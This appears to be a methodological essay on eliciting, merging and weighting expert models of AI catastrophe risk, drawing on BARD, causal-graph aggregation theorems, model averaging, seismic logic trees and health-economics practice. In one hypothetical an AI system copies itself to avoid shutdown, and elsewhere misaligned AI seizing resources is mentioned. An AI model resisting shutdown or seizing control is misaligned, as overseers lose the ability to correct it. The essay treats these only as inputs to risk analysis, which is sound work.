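A better test would have each group fill in the other's model. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests something similar, in which people assign their own probabilities to someone else's breakdown of a problem. For example, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% might be given a list of five things that must all go right for humanity to survive. If she gives each a 95% chance, given the earlier ones, humanity's chance of survival is 77%, which implies a risk of 23% if the list is correct. A concerned participant who puts the risk at 20% but gives 60% to each of six steps towards catastrophe gets a risk of 4.7%. If most people's totals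 changed like this, the choice of structure would explain much of the gap. If the sceptics instead answered 99.9% or more at every step and the concerned group's total stayed near 20%, the groups would be disagreeing about the probabilities.

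## Asking experts to draw the model, and combining what they draw

Sceptics and worried experts can fill in each other's models only if each side has its own model. In most studies of AI risk, the organisers built the model. Even for FRI's conditional trees, where experts suggested the events, researchers wrote the questions. Experts could instead draw their own graphs before giving any probabilities. This would show where they disagree about structure, but the organisers would have to decide what to do with several different graphs.

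Most methods for having experts draw models and then combining them use a *Bayesian network*, in which arrows run from causes to effects without forming a loop and each node has a table of probabilities. A node's *parents* are the nodes whose arrows point to it, and its table needs an entry for every combination of their outcomes.

### Drawing first, numbers later

BARD (Bayesian ARgumentation via Delphi) is an online system that helps groups with no experience of Bayesian networks to build one. Nicholson, Korb and colleagues (2020) describe it in *BARD*. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously and separately, see one another's answers, and then revise their own. A BARD group has a facilitator and any number of members, called analysts, who normally use pseudonyms.

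The analysts begin by reading the problem and noting the main hypotheses and evidence. A group modelling AI catastrophe would need to agree at this point on how to define the outcome, because people who count deaths will draw different graphs from those who count a permanent loss of power. Each analyst then lists variables, starting with the outcome and working outwards to its causes and effects, and says what states each variable can take. BARD also has fields for a description of each variable and a reason for including it, but analysts can leave these blank. For AI risk they should probably be compulsory, since experts such as LeCun and Yampolskiy mean different things by "control".

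Next, the analysts draw the arrows. At every step, they must share their own attempt before they can see anyone else's. This should help with structure in particular, since the mechanics who saw an incomplete fault tree mostly failed to notice what was missing. After sharing, the analysts can discuss their work, copy parts of one another's graphs and go back to earlier steps.

The analysts enter probabilities only after they have a graph. BARD can turn each entry in a probability table into a question, such as how likely a positive drug test is if an athlete has cheated and has not taken a certain medicine. The analysts then test scenarios to see whether the network gives sensible answers. An odd answer may come from a wrong probability or a missing arrow. Finally, they write a report.

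One of BARD's training problems shows how much a single node can matter. A swimmer called Sam has tested positive for steroids twice. About 1% of swimmers cheat, and the test detects 95% of cheats but also gives a positive result for 2% of honest athletes. The probability that Sam cheated is

(0.01 × 0.95²) / (0.01 × 0.95² + 0.99 × 0.02²) = 95.8%.

But Sam's doctor confirms that she was taking a medicine that can cause a positive result. In the example network, the medicine raises the rate of positive results to 10% for honest athletes and 98% for cheats, so the probability that Sam cheated falls to 49.2%. An analyst whose graph had no node for the medicine would still put that probability at 95.8%, even after estimating everything else carefully.

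The facilitator puts together a group version of each step, which may combine several people's work or adopt one person's, and has the final say over it. The analysts can also rate the finished networks or reports and submit the highest-rated one. Either way, the group ends up with one model, which can easily leave out a route to catastrophe that only one member believes in. Organisers who want to study disagreement should also publish the individual graphs.

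Nicholson and colleagues summarise two trials. In one, 29 people worked alone with a version of BARD that had no group features, while 30 others received general training in good reasoning and used ordinary office software. Both groups worked on three problems, each of which contained a tempting mistake. Raters scored the reports without knowing which method each person had used, and the BARD users did substantially better, both overall and on the numerical questions alone.

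The other trial lasted five weeks and compared BARD groups of up to eight analysts and a facilitator with individuals who used Google's office tools and pen-and-paper methods for probability. The groups wrote better reports on all three problems. But Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge that this design cannot separate the effect of BARD from that of working in a group, because they lacked the resources to test groups without BARD. Dropout was also higher in the control group, where 23 of 44 people took part in all five weeks, compared with 145 of the 198 who started with BARD.

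The raters in both trials had marking guides for each problem, but nobody could write a reliable one for AI catastrophe. The trials are good evidence that drawing a network helps people reason about the facts they have, but much weaker evidence that a group would think of the right routes to an event that has never happened. Nicholson and colleagues briefly mention a separate, more relevant experiment, in which even a minimal Delphi-style exchange improved the structure of the networks that groups produced.

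### Three reasonable links and a loop

Voting on each arrow may seem a fair way to combine the graphs if a group has no facilitator to settle disputes. Suppose three experts consider how three conditions affect one another: AI companies race to release new systems, governments regulate them weakly, and a few companies hold great political power. Each link in the table is easy to defend. Governments may relax their rules because they fear losing a race. Weak rules may allow the largest companies to gain power. Powerful companies may race harder because they have more money and fewer people can restrain them.

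| Link | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing → weak rules | yes | no | yes | 2 of 3 |
| Weak rules → concentrated power | yes | yes | no | 2 of 3 |
| Concentrated power → racing | no | yes | yes | 2 of 3 |

Each expert has drawn a chain, but a majority approves each of the three links, and together the links form a loop that no expert drew. The modeller cannot calculate anything from the loop, because the probability of racing depends on concentrated power, which depends on weak rules, which depend on racing.

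Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, construct the same kind of loop from three experts' views about crop yields, famine and political conflict. They also prove that the problem is not confined to majority voting. With three or more variables, no rule for combining graphs can satisfy all of these conditions:

- The rule accepts any set of loop-free graphs that the experts might draw.
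- It always produces a loop-free graph.
- It decides each link only from the experts' opinions about that link, and it treats opinions for and against the link alike.
- No single expert's graph always becomes the group's graph.

The theorem no longer applies if the group gives up one of its conditions. If the experts agree on the order in which events happen, and agree that causes come before effects, nobody can draw an arrow backwards in time, so no vote can create a loop. This is probably the best option for AI risk, where the feedback may be real, although each variable then needs a separate node for each year.

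Another option is to require more votes. With *m* variables and *n* experts, loops become impossible if every link needs more than

((m − 1) / m) × n

votes. For six events and 20 experts, this means at least 17 votes. For the three experts in the table it means unanimity, and none of the links would survive. The group's graph would then treat racing, regulation and corporate power as unrelated, although every expert thinks they are connected.

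Voting link by link can remove a connection that everyone accepts. Five experts might all think that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, one through misalignment, another through war between major powers, and the other three each through a different route. Every link would get one vote out of five, so a majority vote would leave no path from AI to catastrophe in the combined graph. Bradley and colleagues describe this problem but offer no specific remedy.

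A group could also vote on the links in a fixed order and reject any link that would complete a loop. If it worked down the table from the top, it would accept the first two links and reject the third. If it started at the bottom, it would accept the third link and reject the first, so whoever sets the order can influence the result. The order doesn't matter if the group instead chooses the loop-free graph that differs from the experts' graphs on the fewest links, but several graphs may tie.

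Bradley and colleagues accept that it may sometimes be reasonable to let one trusted expert draw the graph and then to ask all the experts for the numbers. Carlsmith's reviewers and Good Judgment's superforecasters worked this way, with Carlsmith as the trusted expert. The method avoids loops, but it leaves the other experts' structural objections out of the model.

### Averaging the numbers can change the graph

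When experts draw identical graphs, averaging their probabilities can produce a result that no longer fits the graph. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 2013) gives an example in which two experts agree that events A and B are independent. One gives each event a probability of 50%, and the other gives A 80% and B 60%. Their probabilities that both events happen are therefore 25% and 48%, which average 36.5%. If A and B were still independent after averaging, this figure would equal the product of their average probabilities, 65% and 55%, which is 35.75%. Because the two figures differ, the group's graph needs an arrow between A and B that neither expert drew.

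Pennock and Wellman prove that other averaging formulas cannot solve this in general, because no rule can meet four conditions at once. The rule must keep events independent whenever all the experts agree that they are, reproduce the experts' opinion when they agree completely, and not simply follow one expert. The relative probability it gives to any two complete descriptions of what happens must also depend only on the experts' probabilities for those two.

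A weighted geometric average preserves some kinds of independence, including the one in this example. It can fail to preserve independence between two causes of the same effect, a very common pattern in models of AI risk. Even if all the experts thought that misalignment and deliberate misuse were independent causes of catastrophe, the two would generally be dependent in the combined opinion.

This dependence may not be a mistake. If A happens, the group should give more weight to the expert who thought A more likely. She also gives B a higher probability, so A is evidence for B even if neither event affects the other. Bradley and colleagues want the combined opinion to respect a unanimous judgement that two events are causally unrelated. A modeller could address both concerns by adding a node that represents which expert is right, with arrows to A and B.

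Bradley and colleagues recommend settling the graph first and then combining the experts' answers separately within each table. This keeps the independences that the graph implies. It also allows different weights for different subjects, so that in a model of famine a climatologist counts for more on rainfall and a political scientist for more on conflict. The experts may also have fewer probabilities to provide, such as nine instead of 15 for one graph of four yes-or-no variables.

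The drawback is that the answer can depend on which way the arrows point. In another of Pennock and Wellman's examples, the experts hold these beliefs:

| | First expert | Second expert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Probability of B if A happens | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Probability of B if A does not happen | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Probability of both | 8% | 64% | 36% |

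Combining the tables separately gives a 50% × 60% = 30% probability that both events happen, not 36%. If each expert's beliefs stay the same but the arrow is drawn from B to A, the same procedure gives 33.3%. Pennock and Wellman show that no rule can meet all four of these conditions at once: working table by table, giving the same result whichever way the arrows run, keeping the experts' shared view when they agree completely, and not simply following one expert.

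This objection is weaker for a causal graph, because the direction of an arrow is part of what the experts believe. But the gap between 30% and 36% remains, and it can be much larger in a long chain, as it was for the two experts who gave 90% and 30% at every step. Organisers have to choose between using the best expert for each table and keeping each expert's answers together.

Experts who reject the agreed graph face a further difficulty: they may not know what the questions mean. Suppose the group has decided that racing leads to weak rules, but one expert believes that weak rules lead to racing and not the reverse. She thinks there is a 50% chance of weak rules. She puts the chance of racing at 80% if the rules are weak and 40% if they are strong. The form asks for the probability of weak rules given racing. If she treats racing as evidence, her answer is

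(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 66.7%.

An expert who does not think racing affects the rules would answer 50% if she imagined that somebody had deliberately started a race. She could instead assume that the group's graph is correct, but Bradley and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone could then derive a probability from her own beliefs. Two experts with identical views could therefore write down different probabilities, and the organisers would mistake this for a parametric disagreement.

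### Merging the parts that fit

Organisers can choose to merge only the graphs that are compatible, as Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020) do in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*. Their models include equations as well as arrows, so each one specifies how a variable's value depends on its parents. Two models are fully compatible if, for every variable that both explain, one of them agrees with the other and contains at least as much detail.

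Suppose one expert draws an arrow from misaligned AI to catastrophe, and another inserts a step between them in which the AI systems seize control of resources. If the experts agree about when misalignment ends in catastrophe, and the second model contains no other influence on catastrophe, the models are compatible, and the merged model uses the second expert's more detailed account. Alrajeh and colleagues prove that a merged model preserves what each original model implies about its own variables. A policymaker can also use it to examine a combination of measures that neither original model could represent.

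Full compatibility is a strict requirement. If one expert thinks political conflict causes famine only by reducing crop yields, and another thinks it causes famine directly, neither account contains the other. A policymaker may still be able to isolate the dispute and merge other parts of the accounts. In one example, two experts agree on three immediate causes of extremism in prisons, including a breakdown of order. But one traces the disorder to corruption and lax management, while the other traces it to rapid growth in prisoner numbers and prisoners' sense of deprivation. The policymaker can still merge their accounts of how prisoners come into contact with radical groups. Two AI experts who disagree about why a system would become dangerous could likewise merge their accounts of how governments respond to warnings.

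Sometimes experts only appear to disagree because they study different causes. Alrajeh and colleagues define a weaker notion of compatibility for such cases, but it can leave gaps in the merged model. For example, one expert may describe what misaligned AI does when competition between countries is at its usual level, and another may describe what fierce competition does when AI is aligned. Neither has said what happens if AI is misaligned and competition is fierce. No method of merging can supply that answer, so the organisers have to ask the experts. Friedenberg and Halpern (2020), in *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, extend the approach to experts whose graphs conflict because they focus on different parts of a problem.

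When models remain incompatible, Alrajeh and colleagues give each possible combination of them a probability. They add a third expert to the famine example, who agrees with the second but adds government corruption as a cause of political conflict. The policymaker has 40% confidence in the first expert, 60% in the second and 50% in the third, and treats these as independent. The first expert cannot be right if either of the others is, which leaves four possible combinations.

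| Who is right | Calculation | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first expert | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08 | 14% |
| Only the second | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 32% |
| Only the third | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12 | 21% |
| The second and the third | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 32% |

Merging the second and third models gives the third, so the model that includes corruption has a probability of 54%. A campaign against corruption can reduce famine only if that model is right.

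The calculation leaves out the possibility that all three experts are wrong, which has a weight of 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12 and would make up 18% of the total if included. That share should be higher if the experts have similar training and tend to make the same mistakes. The omission is serious for AI catastrophe because it amounts to assuming that someone on the panel has already drawn the right graph.

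Alrajeh and colleagues present their method as a way around the impossibility theorem. They reject the requirement to treat opinions for and against a link alike. When two compatible models contain the same variables, the merged model includes a link only if both experts drew it. The method also avoids the theorem in a simpler way, because it doesn't require every set of experts to end up with a single graph. It assumes that experts who use the same name for a variable mean the same thing, so the variables have to be defined first.

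### Who drew SaferAI's models

The organisation SaferAI has built Bayesian networks of AI risk and asked experts to fill them in. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general approach, intended for cyberattacks, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For misuse, the approach multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. The chance of success comes from a network in which an attacker has to complete some steps and can choose between others. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this to nine types of cyberattack.

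The SaferAI team drew the structure. Existing lists of attackers, targets and methods gave up to 560 combinations, from which the team chose nine scenarios with the help of four cybersecurity experts. The team then divided each attack into steps using a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, and one expert reviewed each model before the team added the effects of AI. These experts could suggest changes, but they were commenting on the team's draft. BARD is designed to prevent this by having experts make a first attempt in private.

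Nine experts then estimated the effects of AI for only one of the nine models, in two rounds with a discussion in between. The questions, like those in an earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), link risk to an AI system's performance on standard tests. For example, an expert might estimate the chance that a criminal group could develop a certain kind of malware if its AI system could solve a particular task but nothing harder. The team also used language models as stand-ins for experts to produce estimates on a larger scale. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems available at the time than without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

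The team tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities in a model, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is reassuring about reviewers' ability to catch wrong probabilities, but it is little evidence that they would catch errors in the model's structure. A comparable test would delete a step or an alternative route and see whether the reviewer pointed out that it was missing. The fault-tree experiments suggest that many reviewers would not point out the omission.

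Bayesian networks have a standard way to allow for missing routes, called a *leak* term. It works like a residual branch. If any one of several independent routes is enough for an attack to succeed, and *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are their chances of success, then

P(success) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Two routes with a 10% chance each give a total of 19%. Adding a 5% leak for unlisted routes would raise this to 23%. Murray and colleagues say they do not claim to have included every route, but they set the leak to zero for simplicity, so an attack that fits the scenario but uses an unlisted route adds nothing to the calculated risk.

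In each run, their simulation takes all the answers from the same expert, whereas Froolow's mixed answers from different people. This handles disagreement about parameters well in one respect, because if one expert is worried about every step, the results will reflect that. But the network stays the same in every run, so the range of results includes no uncertainty about its structure.

Murray and colleagues discuss several structural doubts in words instead. A detailed network will miss some possibilities that an expert making a single overall estimate would have included, perhaps unconsciously. The team's choice of scenarios also favours familiar kinds of attack. They thought this might be justified for 12-month forecasts, because new kinds of attack would probably make up a small part of the risk over that period. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points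 out that attackers adapt to new defences, which quickly makes models based on past data obsolete.

They also leave out a link between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although they expect easier attacks to attract more people. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose it is equally likely that AI makes an attack easy, with 100 attackers who each have a 20% chance, or leaves it hard, with 10 attackers who each have a 2% chance. If each attacker tries once, the expected number of successful attacks is

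(0.5 × 100 × 20%) + (0.5 × 10 × 2%) = 10.1.

A model without the link would multiply the average number of attackers, 55, by the average chance of success, 11%, and get about 6.

SaferAI could measure some of this uncertainty by asking several experts to draw their own networks for the same attack, then filling in each one and publishing the range of results. This would take considerable expert time. Estimating the effects of AI in a single network already takes experts up to a month of part-time work, and few people know enough about both AI and cybersecurity to do it.

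## Weighting several rival models

When experts' graphs are too different to merge, organisers can keep several of them and combine the results. *Model averaging* means giving each rival structure a weight and taking the weighted mean of the probabilities that the structures produce. Write C for the catastrophe, Mᵢ for the event that structure number *i* is the right one, and wᵢ for the weight on it. Then

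P(C) = Σ wᵢ P(C | Mᵢ),

where Σ means "add up over all the structures" and the weights total 100%. The formula follows from the rules of probability if exactly one of the structures is right and each weight is the probability that it is the right one. Structural disagreement then becomes a disagreement about the weights.

### One number from three models

In an invented example, a government has three models of AI catastrophe. The first is a chain of steps like Carlsmith's and gives a 5% risk. The second lists things that must go right for humanity to survive, as Soares prefers, and gives a 65% risk. The third treats AI as a normal technology and gives a 0.5% risk. Two advisers propose different weights for the models.

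| Structure | Risk | First adviser's weight | Contribution | Second adviser's weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of steps | 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 70% | 3.5% |
| Requirements for survival | 65% | 20% | 13% | 5% | 3.25% |
| Normal technology | 0.5% | 30% | 0.15% | 25% | 0.125% |
| Average | | | 15.65% | | 6.9% |

Both advisers give most weight to the chain, and neither has changed a number inside any model, but the first adviser's average is more than twice the second's. Nearly all of the difference comes from how much weight each gives the survival model, which contributes 13 of the first adviser's 15.65 points.

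Each model also has uncertain parameters. If varying them gives standard deviations of 4, 15 and 0.5 percentage points for the three models, the government can split the total variance into two parts. Writing pᵢ for the risk in each model, vᵢ for its variance and p̄ for the overall average,

total variance = Σ wᵢvᵢ + Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p̄)².

The first sum is the variance within the models and the second is the variance between them. With the first adviser's weights, and in squared percentage points,

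within: (0.5 × 4²) + (0.2 × 15²) + (0.3 × 0.5²) = 53

between: (0.5 × 10.65²) + (0.2 × 49.35²) + (0.3 × 15.15²) = 613.

Differences between the models account for 92% of the total variance, so even perfect knowledge of every parameter would remove only the other 8%. A government that used the chain model alone would report a standard deviation of 4 points, compared with 26 for all three models together. SaferAI's cyberattack estimates leave out the variance from differences between models, because Murray and colleagues asked experts for confidence intervals that cover their uncertainty "within the bounds of the model".

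None of the three models gives a risk near 16%, and an expert committed to any one of them would reject that figure. Averages of people's opinions can be just as unrepresentative. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports a survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, and the high answers pulled the mean to more than three times the median.

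The average is misleading only as a description of what experts think. It can still be the right figure for someone who must decide how much to spend on prevention and is unsure which model to believe, just as the ordinary average was right for the bet on two coins.

### Learning the weights from data

Weather forecasters do not have to set their weights by opinion. *Bayesian model averaging* starts from a prior weight for each model and multiplies it by the probability that the model gave to the data, *y*:

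new weight ∝ prior weight × P(y | Mᵢ).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and dividing by the sum makes the new weights add up to 100%. Because a model's parameters θ are uncertain, P(y | Mᵢ) is an average over all their possible values:

P(y | Mᵢ) = ∫ P(y | θ, Mᵢ) P(θ | Mᵢ) dθ.

This average penalises very flexible models. A model that could fit almost any weather spreads its probability over many outcomes, so it assigns little to the weather that occurred.

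Weather forecasters can repeat the calculation every day. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, cite evidence that Bayesian model averaging produces well-calibrated weather forecasts with narrower ranges than a raw collection of models. But according to *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023), the weights almost always concentrate on a single model as data accumulate, and the resulting predictions are often worse than those from other ways of combining models. The least bad model can end up with nearly all the weight even if every model is wrong. An alternative called *stacking* chooses the weights that make the combined forecast most accurate, but it also needs a record of outcomes.

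Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe so far is evidence, but very weak evidence. Suppose the government's three models had given a 0.1%, 2% and 0% chance of a catastrophe by now. If each model's own estimate stayed the same, updating the first adviser's weights on that absence would lower the average only from 15.65% to 15.5%.

Earlier warning signs could be more informative. Suppose evaluators discover that an AI system has copied itself to avoid being shut down, and the probability of this was 40%, 80% and 10% under the three models. Multiplying these probabilities by the first adviser's weights gives 0.20, 0.16 and 0.03, which rescale to new weights of 51%, 41% and 8%. The average risk rises to 29%.

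Models of catastrophe rarely include a probability for such an event, so somebody has to supply it by judgement. People who see AI as a normal technology might say that they always expected poorly restricted systems to misbehave, and that their model's figure should be 50% instead of 10%. The average would then be 22%. The two sides would disagree about what each model had predicted, even though they agreed about what happened.

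### Logic trees for earthquakes

Earthquake engineers also have little data on the events that matter most, because very large earthquakes at any one site may be thousands of years apart. They routinely use a *logic tree*, a diagram whose branches are alternative models or values, each with a weight. The branches at one node might be different locations for the faults, and those at the next might be different equations for predicting the shaking at a given distance from an earthquake. Analysts calculate the hazard for every path through the tree and multiply the weights along it.

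In an invented example, analysts put 60% on fault map A and 40% on map B, then 70% on equation 1 and 30% on equation 2.

| Path | Weight | Yearly chance of shaking beyond what a plant can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Map A, equation 1 | 42% | 2 in 10,000 |
| Map A, equation 2 | 18% | 6 in 10,000 |
| Map B, equation 1 | 28% | 3 in 10,000 |
| Map B, equation 2 | 12% | 12 in 10,000 |

The weighted mean is 4.2 in 10,000, but the median is 3. Seismologists disagree about which kind of summary to use.

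In the United States, experts' rival models led to disputes over how much earthquake shaking designers should allow for. Two government agencies and an electricity industry research institute therefore sponsored the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Its 1997 report concluded that differences between past studies came more from their procedures than from technical matters.

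The SSHAC process gives experts separate roles. Proponents argue for particular models. Evaluators question them, set aside any model they favour themselves, and build a tree that represents the "center, body, and range" of technically defensible interpretations. Peer reviewers follow the work as it happens. The US Geological Survey (2009) drew lessons from early applications, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes current guidance in *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*.

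SSHAC evaluators therefore judge the state of a whole field. A comparable panel on AI would have to hear Soares, Thorstad and Narayanan defend their models, then choose weights that a well-informed outsider could accept. The process improves only the parts of a study that it covers. The NRC says critical facilities have used it for more than 15 years to model earthquake sources and ground motion. But analysts often worked outside the process when estimating how local soil and rock change the shaking, and that part did not benefit from the same systematic comparison of alternatives.

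### Are the branches really alternatives?

Bommer and Scherbaum (2008), in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, doubt that the branches of a logic tree can in practice be both mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive. Two branches may both be partly right, and the tree may omit the right model.

Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, replies that this prevents weights from being probabilities only if a branch represents the claim that a model is true. A weight could instead be the probability that a model is the best of those on the tree, since exactly one model can be best. The weights can then be probabilities, but their link to the final risk is weaker. Even if Carlsmith's chain were the best available model of AI catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe might not be the 5% it gives, because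 the chain could still omit a major route.

Many models of AI catastrophe describe different routes that could coexist, so they are not rivals. The expert who gave Carlsmith's chain 5%, for example, put the risk at 30% if the chain failed, because of a race between obedient AI systems. If organisers treated the chain and the race as competing models with equal weights, they would average 5% and 30% and get 17.5%, but her total was 33.5%. Organisers should therefore put compatible routes into one model and use weights only for claims that cannot both be true.

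Analysts also need to make sure that the models predict the same quantity. *On the use of logic trees for ground-motion prediction equations* explains that rival equations often define shaking, or the variables that predict it, in different ways, so analysts must convert them to common definitions before combining them. Models of AI risk differ in their deadlines and definitions of catastrophe. Converting between deadlines requires a model of how the risk changes over time. For example, a 5% risk between 2027 and 2070 becomes about 8% by 2100 if the annual risk is constant, but stays near 5% if the danger passes once people have learned to control the first powerful systems.

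### Rival theories of cancer

Toxicologists have used a similar tree for disagreements about how a chemical causes harm. *Use of Probabilistic Expert Judgment in Uncertainty Analysis of Carcinogenic Potency* (Evans and colleagues, 1994) studied chloroform in drinking water. A panel of science-policy specialists chose experts in cancer biology, how the body processes chemicals, and the relationship between dose and risk. At a workshop, the experts reviewed the data, received training in giving probabilities, and agreed on a single tree based on biological theories of how cancer starts. Combining each expert's probabilities for the branches with the data produced a separate risk distribution for each expert.

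The choice of theory matters because only some theories imply a safe dose. In an invented example, one theory implies a risk of ten in a million and another implies none. An expert who gives the first theory a 5% probability gets an average risk of 0.5 in a million, while an expert who gives it 80% gets eight in a million.

The experts' results differed considerably. At 100 parts per billion of chloroform, some found essentially no risk, while others gave at least some probability to risks large enough to concern regulators. Risk estimates based on liver tumours in animals were much lower than those based on kidney tumours. The experts still disagreed when using the shared tree, but the tree let Evans and colleagues trace the differences to particular scientific disputes. They also discussed several ways of combining the experts' distributions, and the strengths and weaknesses of the approach.

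This is probably the closest precedent for AI risk, because the experts built the list of theories together and then disagreed openly about the weights. But they had animal experiments to discuss, and they all had to accept one tree. An expert who rejects how the tree divides up the problem may refuse to do so.

### Health economics

Health economists use models to decide whether a treatment is worth its cost. Jackson, Sharples and Thompson, in *Structural and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian cost effectiveness models*, count several choices as structural, including which clinical events the model contains, how patients can move between health states, and whether the chance of each move changes over time. Where data can test these choices, statistical methods can provide weights for the rival models.

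Analysts often cannot test rival model structures against the data. They commonly calculate the result for each structure and show the results side by side, leaving the decision-maker to judge which is credible. *Characterizing Structural Uncertainty in Decision Analytic Models* reviews the alternatives to this practice. Bojke, Claxton and Bravo Vergel (2006), in *Using Expert Elicitation to Resolve Issues of Structural Uncertainty*, object that neither side-by-side reporting nor model averaging measures the scale of the uncertainty or helps anyone decide what further evidence to collect. They would turn the disputed assumption into a parameter and ask experts about it.

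Suppose a drug costs £30,000 per patient and the health service will pay £25,000 for each extra year of healthy life. If the drug's benefit lasts for life, a patient gains two healthy years, worth £20,000 more than the cost. If the benefit ends with the treatment, the patient gains half a healthy year, worth £17,500 less than the cost. If the two assumptions get equal weight, the average gain is £1,250, so the service should buy the drug. But if it could first find out which assumption was right, it would buy only in the first case, for an average gain of £10,000. Finding out is therefore worth up to £8,750 per patient. A modeller could also replace the two extremes with a parameter for how long the benefit lasts. Experts could give a distribution for it, which a trial could later narrow.

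*A Framework for Addressing Structural Uncertainty in Decision Models* combines these approaches. The modeller first adds parameters that cover all the structural choices. If relevant data exist, the modeller averages the versions with and without each parameter, weighting each version by how well it predicts the data. If there are no data, experts supply distributions for the extra parameters. The final range reflects uncertainty about assumptions that the original model treated as certain.

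These methods work best when structures differ in one or two identifiable assumptions, such as how long a benefit lasts. It is harder to find a parameter that turns Carlsmith's chain into a model of gradual disempowerment. Health economists' practice has also lagged behind their methods. *Exploring structural uncertainty in model-based economic evaluations* notes that the subject has received relatively little attention in guidelines from national funding bodies, including Australia's.

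### Copies, gaps and zeros

If organisers give every model equal weight, the result depends on how many versions of each idea people have written down. The government's three models have an equal-weight average of 23.5%. Adding Carlsmith's three-premise version of his argument, which gives 4.6%, lowers the average to 18.8%. Adding a second list of requirements for survival, with a risk of 60%, would instead raise it to 32.6%. *A model based approach to AI existential risk*, which describes a working model from the MTAIR project, warns against counting arguments for this reason. It mentions a count of as many as five partly overlapping worldviews in the field. Organisers could weight each family of models and divide that weight among its members, but they would have to judge which models belong together.

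Agreement between models is also less reassuring when the models overlap. Jackson, Raman and colleagues suggest that confidence should rise when models with different assumptions reach similar results. But in Draper's example, averaging the ten oil-market models would have given a fairly confident price forecast that was three times too high. The actual price was more than three standard deviations below the forecast mean.

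The right model may also be one that nobody has proposed. The first adviser could reserve 20% of the weight for this possibility and shrink the other weights in proportion. The three known models would then contribute 12.5 percentage points, and the unknown ones could contribute from zero to 20, for a total between 12.5% and 32.5%. If the adviser assumes that unknown models carry the same average risk as the known ones, the total stays at 15.65%, the same as without the reserve.

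Alrajeh and colleagues let the policymaker choose the weights, but they also let an unsure expert submit several models with a probability for each. This separates the expert's doubts from the policymaker's doubts about the expert. For example, a worried expert might give the government's three models 30%, 65% and 5%, while a sceptic gives them 30%, 1% and 69%. Their overall probabilities of catastrophe are then 43.8% and 2.5%. If the organisers publish the weights, readers can see that the two experts disagree about the survival model but give equal weight to Carlsmith's chain.

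If a sceptic gives the survival model zero weight, no evidence can raise it, because Bayesian updating multiplies the old weight. If the sceptic had given the model 1%, evidence 50 times as likely under that model as under the others would raise its weight to 34%. When experts' weights are combined with a geometric average, one expert's zero eliminates a model for the whole group. An ordinary average gives a weight of 20% to a model that one expert in five fully believes and the rest reject, though that figure depends on whom the organisers invited.

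### Keith's objection

In *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, the climate researcher David Keith (1996) argued that organisers should often not combine the judgments of experts who hold different models. The share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. If a panel has eight members from one school of thought and two from another, a weight of 80% on the first school reflects how the organisers recruited the panel. Averaging the experts' answers can also hide that the best policy depends on which model is right. In Keith's view, a policymaker should first work out what to do under each expert's view, and combine the views only if the disagreement makes little difference to the decision.

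This is a strong objection to letting the number of experts determine the weights. It applies less to SSHAC's evaluators, who are supposed to weigh the arguments rather than count how many experts hold each view. Policymakers also can't avoid weighting, because every decision involves treating some models as more credible than others. A government that sees risk estimates of 5%, 65% and 0.5% and then does nothing has implicitly given the second model very little weight.

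A policymaker can instead look for a policy that works reasonably well under every model. In the same issue of *Climatic Change* as Keith's article, Lempert, Schlesinger and Bankes compared fixed climate policies with an adaptive one that changed as evidence came in. Each fixed policy did well where its assumptions held but could fail badly elsewhere, while the adaptive policy avoided the worst mistakes. Adapting is less useful if an AI catastrophe could come without warning, and the models differ on whether it could.

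The next table applies the idea to the government's three models. It shows the risk after each policy, using invented figures and ignoring costs.

| Policy | Chain of steps | Requirements for survival | Normal technology | Average, first adviser | Average, second adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 65% | 0.5% | 15.7% | 6.9% |
| Alignment research | 3% | 60% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 5.2% |
| Limits on what AI systems can access | 3.5% | 57% | 0.3% | 13.2% | 5.4% |
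| A long pause in development | 3.5% | 45% | 3% | 11.7% | 5.5% |

The first adviser's weights favour the pause and the second adviser's favour alignment research. Limits on access reduce the risk under all three models, though they are not the best policy under either adviser's weights. The pause raises the risk under the normal-technology model, perhaps by concentrating power, so a government that refuses to increase the risk under any credible model would reject the pause.

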